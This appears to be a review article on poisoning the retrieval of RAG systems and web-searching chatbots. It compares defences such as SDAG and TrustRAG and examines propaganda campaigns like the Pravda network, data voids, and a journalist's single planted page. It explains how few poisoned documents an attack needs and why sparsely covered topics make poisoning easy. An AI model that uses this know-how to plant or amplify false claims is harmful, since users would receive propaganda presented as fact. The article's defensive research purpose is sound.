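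When a question can only be answered by combining documents, isolation loses the right answer and makes the attack easier. Suppose a user asks in which country the director of a certain film was born. One page names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace without mentioning the film. Neither page answers the question alone, so the model, which reads each document separately, abstains on every unpoisoned one. A single poisoned document that names a country then wins by one vote to none.

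The evidence fits this account. Zhang and colleagues found that HODOR markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method against one PoisonedRAG text. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer, the number of answers that endorsed the false claim fell from 42 to 20 out of 100. On HotpotQA, it fell only from 35 to 34. With five poisoned texts, 58 answers on HotpotQA and 47 on Natural Questions still endorsed the false claim, because the attacker had the majority.

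Dekel and colleagues developed a milder form of isolation, Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG). In a language model, attention lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens, so a poisoned document can affect how the model represents an honest one that follows it. With SDAG, a token in a document can draw on the instructions and the earlier part of the same document, but not on other documents. The question and the answer come after the documents and can draw on all of them, so the model can still combine facts while it writes. SDAG changes only the attention mask, a table of which tokens may draw on which others, and needs no retraining.

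With one poisoned document among five, SDAG cut the ASR of a Llama model from 68% to 41% on HotpotQA, from 47% to 20% on TriviaQA and from 41% to 17% on Natural Questions. Accuracy rose on all three, including HotpotQA, where voting works less well. SDAG was weaker against two poisoned documents, cutting the HotpotQA rate only from 77% to 63%. RAGDefender was stronger against two poisoned documents than against one, and using both defences brought that rate down to 28%.

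SDAG has no formal guarantee. Blocking attention reduced accuracy when there was no attack, although a short period of fine-tuning recovered the loss. An operator also has to control the model's attention mask, so SDAG can't be used with commercial models available only through an online service.

*RAGuard* (2026) has the model answer from the whole top-k, then again with each document removed in turn, so five documents take six answers. If removing a document changes the answer, that document is suspect. This should expose a single poisoned text that outweighs the others, or either of two poisoned texts that work only together. It should miss redundant texts, such as PoisonedRAG's five, because four copies of the false claim remain when one is removed. It may also flag the only honest document that contains the right answer. *RAGuard* hasn't been tested against PoisonedRAG.

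### How the scoring changes the verdict

Researchers usually judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Dahal and Xiong found that the ranking of defences depends on how one counts a successful attack. They scored the same outputs by string matching and with their language-model judge of endorsement. They adapted parts of the released defences to a common system, so the results don't exactly reproduce the originals. The table counts outputs per 100 questions with one poisoned text.

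| Defence | HotpotQA, string found | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string found | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword vote | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA when measured by string matching, because it removed the false answer from 20 outputs and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of outputs and found that the defence had stopped the model from endorsing the false answer in 16 of the 20 apparent successes. Only six of the 20 apparent failures were real. In the other 14, the output mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. String matching counts such mentions as failures, which lowers TrustRAG's score because it tends to produce long explanations that discuss the conflict between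 sources.

The instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made results worse on both measures and both datasets. On HotpotQA, endorsements rose from 35 to 61. Dahal and Xiong don't establish why, but developers can't assume that adding such an instruction to a prompt is harmless.

Comparing a defence with the unpoisoned system can mislead too. On HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 17 outputs without poisoning and 60 with it, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, it appeared in 29 and 60, an increase of only 31. Poisoning therefore seems to do less harm once TrustRAG is in place:

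(60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12

But the count under attack didn't fall. The whole improvement of 12 comes from TrustRAG's outputs mentioning the false answer more often when there was no attack.

Even a careful count of endorsements doesn't show whether users got the right answer. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero. A defence can also replace the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. With two poisoned documents among five, SDAG lowered the ASR on Natural Questions from 52% to 39%, while accuracy fell from 25% to 23%. Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish how often TrustRAG answered correctly. They asked 200 ordinary questions from each dataset, and the judge couldn't classify TrustRAG's answer as correct or incorrect for 147 of them on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions.

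Small software errors can affect results as much as the choice of measure. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's system saved only the first line of the keyword method's final response, so the defence seemed to reduce the number of false answers on HotpotQA to 23 with one poisoned text and 26 with five. With the complete responses, the counts were 60 and 91.

### Provenance and limits on who can add documents

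All of these defences use the content of documents to infer who added them, which an operator might know directly. Researchers have done much less work on using that direct knowledge. Xu and colleagues found only four works mainly about protecting the corpus, far fewer than the papers on attacks that begin in the corpus. Two of the four concern the origin of documents. *D-RAG* distributes access control and records of origin among several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from a document to an answer. *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?* trace a bad answer back to the responsible passages, so that the operator can remove them after the damage has occurred.

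A cryptographic signature shows who published a document and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the document is true, since an employee could sign a false report. Signatures help against poisoning by letting a system count authors instead of documents. A retriever that allowed each author one place in the top 5 would leave four for other people, however many texts an attacker had added.

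Limiting each author to one place in the top 5 might roughly halve PoisonedRAG's success, since in experiments the attack was about half as successful with one text there as with five. The limit would help much less against CorruptRAG, which needs only one document. Its effectiveness also depends on the cost of a new identity, since an attacker who can open five free accounts gets five places.

Restricting who can write to the corpus avoids the problem of identities, at least for private collections. The best available evidence for this defence is indirect. The attack of Pereira and colleagues worked better when it reached both databases instead of one, which suggests that keeping even one source closed to the attacker helps somewhat. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that strict controls on new documents or manual review could make their attack harder, but they didn't test either. A search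 engine that indexes the open web can't apply such controls without losing much of its usefulness.

A system that records where its documents came from also has to use that information when it writes the answer. Schuster and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model give less weight to repeated text, but differently worded documents by one author don't look like repetition. The model could discount them reliably only if the system itself supplied the author's identity.

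## Observations of deployed systems: mass publication, data voids and single pages

Public chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini search the open web, where anyone can add documents. Researchers and journalists have tested how these chatbots respond to false pages published by propagandists, companies and one prankster. The testers can read a chatbot's answer and any links it gives but can't inspect the search behind it, so they can tell whether false pages affected the answer but seldom how they did so.

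### The Pravda network

The main real-world case of one message spread over many pages is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and publishes in dozens of languages for 49 countries. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, using sites that look independent, some of them named after Ukrainian cities or subjects such as NATO. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year.

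The network's sites have few readers. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, agrees. It cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. This evidence of the network's purpose is indirect, and the sites may simply be propaganda that failed to attract readers.

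The network creates agreement between documents without independent sources, because one official's claim can appear on dozens of sites. Repetition bias could make a model that reads several copies more likely to accept the claim. But a chatbot reads only a few pages per question, so most of the 3.6 million articles cannot directly affect any given answer.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot about each claim in three ways: by asking neutrally whether the claim was true ("innocent"), by writing as if it were true ("leading"), and by trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.

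Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's claims, three concerned well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had debunked, and five concerned details found only in the network's stories.

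| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ far more on how often chatbots repeated the claims than on how often they linked to the network. The network's pages therefore seem to have appeared at fairly similar rates, and most of the gap in repetition must come from what the chatbots wrote and how the auditors scored it.

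The wording of the questions probably explains a large part of the difference between the two studies' results. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's network Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. If its innocent prompts had produced false answers only 5% of the time, the leading and malign prompts would have had to produce them 48% of the time on average to give the overall result. NewsGuard did not publish separate figures for each kind of prompt, so nobody can check the actual rates.

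Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, measured the effect of wording directly for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In 300 answers about the war, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased ones and 24% of malicious ones. The rate for malicious questions was roughly double the rate for neutral ones, a much smaller difference than the sixfold gap between the audits. The measure was also different, because this study counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a source to reject its claim.

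The scoring rules widened the gap further. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including smaller ones. Timing may have mattered too, because Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions on 22 April 2025, several weeks after NewsGuard published its results. By then, companies could have blocked some of the sites, and reports debunking the claims had begun to appear.

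Neither percentage is a good estimate for chatbots in general. Alyukov and colleagues found all 34 links in five of their 52 combinations of question and chatbot. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34, and for three of the questions it linked to the network all eight times. Asking a question eight times shows that the answer is stable but adds little evidence about other questions. A different set of 13 questions could easily have produced 2% or 20%.

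Most answers that repeated a false claim also had no link to the network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never linked to the network. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link, although up to 90 of these could have come from two chatbots that don't show their sources.

### How each side reads the results

NewsGuard sees its results as evidence that the network has succeeded in manipulating chatbots. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, argues that propagandists exploit subjects with little reliable coverage and publish so many copies of a claim that chatbots almost inevitably repeat it. When NewsGuard repeated its tests in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian claims from other sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells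 data that AI companies can use to block such claims.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that false claims appear in answers but doubt that grooming is the reason. They argue that if grooming worked, links to the network should appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they found none in the 96 answers about well-known falsehoods. They also think a network designed to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

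Their first argument sets too high a standard for a successful attack. A network that tried to influence every answer would still succeed mostly where it had little competition, so the pattern of links shows where its pages reach the answers, not why somebody published them. The second argument is better evidence about intent, but an operator who can copy articles automatically has little reason to choose between subjects. Both sides agree that gaps in coverage matter, but they disagree about whether the volume of pages also matters.

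### Data voids

A data void, a concept from research on search engines, is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable information. Data voids make both conditions for a poisoning attack easier to meet. Even the best pages may be only loosely related to the question, so almost any page about the exact subject reaches the top-k without optimisation. The model then receives one page that answers the question and several that don't, and it probably learnt nothing about the subject in training.

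Agreement between documents may be unnecessary in this case, because there is no opposing claim to outweigh. The removal tests on PoisonedRAG support this, since one poisoned text was nearly as effective as five once the unpoisoned documents were removed.

Invented events also create data voids. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in an attack on Ukraine. The pilot did not exist, so nobody had written anything that could contradict the story. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it. A denial can fill the void, but only after someone notices the claim.

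*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested language models in the summer of 2026 with questions on topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers about contested or false claims, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

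Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and presented 28% as true, while Mistral flagged or contradicted 20% and presented 48% as true. As a share of all 128 answers, about 20% presented the claim as true for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Asked about the capture of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

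All of GDI's questions came from data voids, so the test doesn't show how much lower the rates would have been on well-covered subjects. Russian state sources also appear in answers outside data voids. Maristany de las Casas asked about subjects with plenty of coverage, such as divisions within NATO, and found these sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions. Only two links in all 300 answers led to the Pravda network. Apparently, RT and other established outlets can appear in results on well-covered subjects, though the network's copies rarely do.

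Data voids may also depend on language. Sadeghi refers to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but all five languages have large news industries.

Many copies may still help the attacker in a data void by making a claim harder to remove. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, 30 of 34 matched answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from excluding the sites, but the result fits what NewsGuard saw in May 2025, when chatbots that no longer cited the network retrieved the same claims from other sources.

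### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether a single page would be enough to influence the answers of deployed systems. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota, and filled the rest of the list with real colleagues who had agreed to take part and people he had made up.

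Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Claude was not fooled. Claude's search may not have returned the page, or the model may have read the page and rejected its claim, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

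The subject was an almost complete data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data showed practically no interest in the subject. No honest page offered a competing answer, and no model could have known a better one. The test therefore shows how little an attacker needs in the easiest case, but not whether one page could change an answer about a well-known politician.

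Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by their skill with hula hoops. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI summary described two of the officers.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article that put her first, but the chatbot went on naming Germain. By then, besides his original page, there were several blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was false. Germain thinks the chatbot kept naming him because of these extra pages. If so, agreement between pages mattered as soon as there were two rival claims in what had been a data void, and even a debunking page may have helped the original. But this was one informal attempt, and the companies may have changed their systems in the meantime.

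The debunking eventually reached at least one chatbot. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes an answer from Grok that describes Germain's page as a deliberate fake. One comment is weak evidence, but one would expect such a correction once a better source exists.

The stakes are higher when companies use the same method. Germain found AI answers about health products and retirement savings that relied on promotional material. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. In *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*, McKaye (2026) reports that Google's spam policy explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI responses by June 2026, but doubts that Google can enforce the rule.

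### Audits from the second half of 2026

The largest recent audit concerns another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this self-described human rights group, which the EU and the US have sanctioned. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned five models about them in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

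The answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "synthetic laundering", meaning that one source appears to be many. Miller, who led the research, believes that the operators designed their pages for AI systems, partly because 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. This is weak evidence at best, because a publisher who only wanted to appear in search results would also admit crawlers. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a sharply critical blog post, accepts that the models went along with leading questions about one time in six but rejects the conclusion about deliberate design.

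OpenAI and Mistral questioned whether the results apply to their products. OpenAI said the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said Demos had tested its raw models, not a finished assistant with its own checks. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company has a team that looks for foreign influence operations. Google and xAI had not replied by publication. OpenAI's and Mistral's objections are reasonable, but GDI found the same kind of failure in newer models.

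Journalists have continued to find sanctioned outlets in chatbots' answers. In September, The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reported that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots gave users access to such material. The Pravda network appeared less often in a test by the German broadcaster NDR. Chatbots cited the network for only two of 30 questions, although its German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

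At the end of 2026, chatbots still present planted claims as true, and do so often when auditors choose subjects with little honest coverage. The audits don't show a trend, because each used different questions, models and definitions of failure. They also provide little evidence of how often ordinary users see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the figure at 500,000 or more a month in the EU for answers about Ukraine. That estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, including Ukraine's popularity as a Google search term, which may differ from its popularity as a chatbot topic.

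### Training data or retrieval

A false claim can enter an answer through the search results or the model's training, and the answer's wording usually doesn't show which. Links don't reliably show it either. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, and GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing citations.

Germain's test is the clearest case of retrieval. Developers don't retrain and release a model within a day of somebody publishing a web page, so ChatGPT and Google must have found the page by searching. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the Pravda network, which has been publishing since 2022, because models could have learned its claims in training.

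The Pravda network's articles have reached collections that developers use for training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in April 2026, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, up from 37 a year earlier. But developers filter this archive, and a page's presence there doesn't mean that a model learns it. Llama 3.1 405B could complete an RT article about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but it couldn't do this for pages from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of them. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network in this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed.

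Testing models without web access partly solves this problem. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda. Claude models scored highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, although a Claude model graded the answers. According to gentic.news, the models had no search tool, so the differences must come from their training. The gap between Claude and Mistral in GDI's audit may therefore have little to do with which pages each one found.

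An outside auditor also can't see which pages the search returned, in what order, or which ones the model ignored, so the auditor can't tell whether the model repeated a claim because several copies agreed or because one copy had no competition. A company could find out by running the removal test on its own system, taking out all the copies but one and asking again.

There is equally little evidence about embeddings. The GASLITE researchers optimised the passages in their simulated case studies themselves and could compare them with plain ones. Viginum, the French agency that first identified the Pravda network, describes ordinary search engine optimisation, which doesn't require access to an embedding model. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues examined the network's pages for text optimised for an embedding model. The network may not need such text, since a story about American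 laboratories in Armenia already contains most of the words in a question about them.
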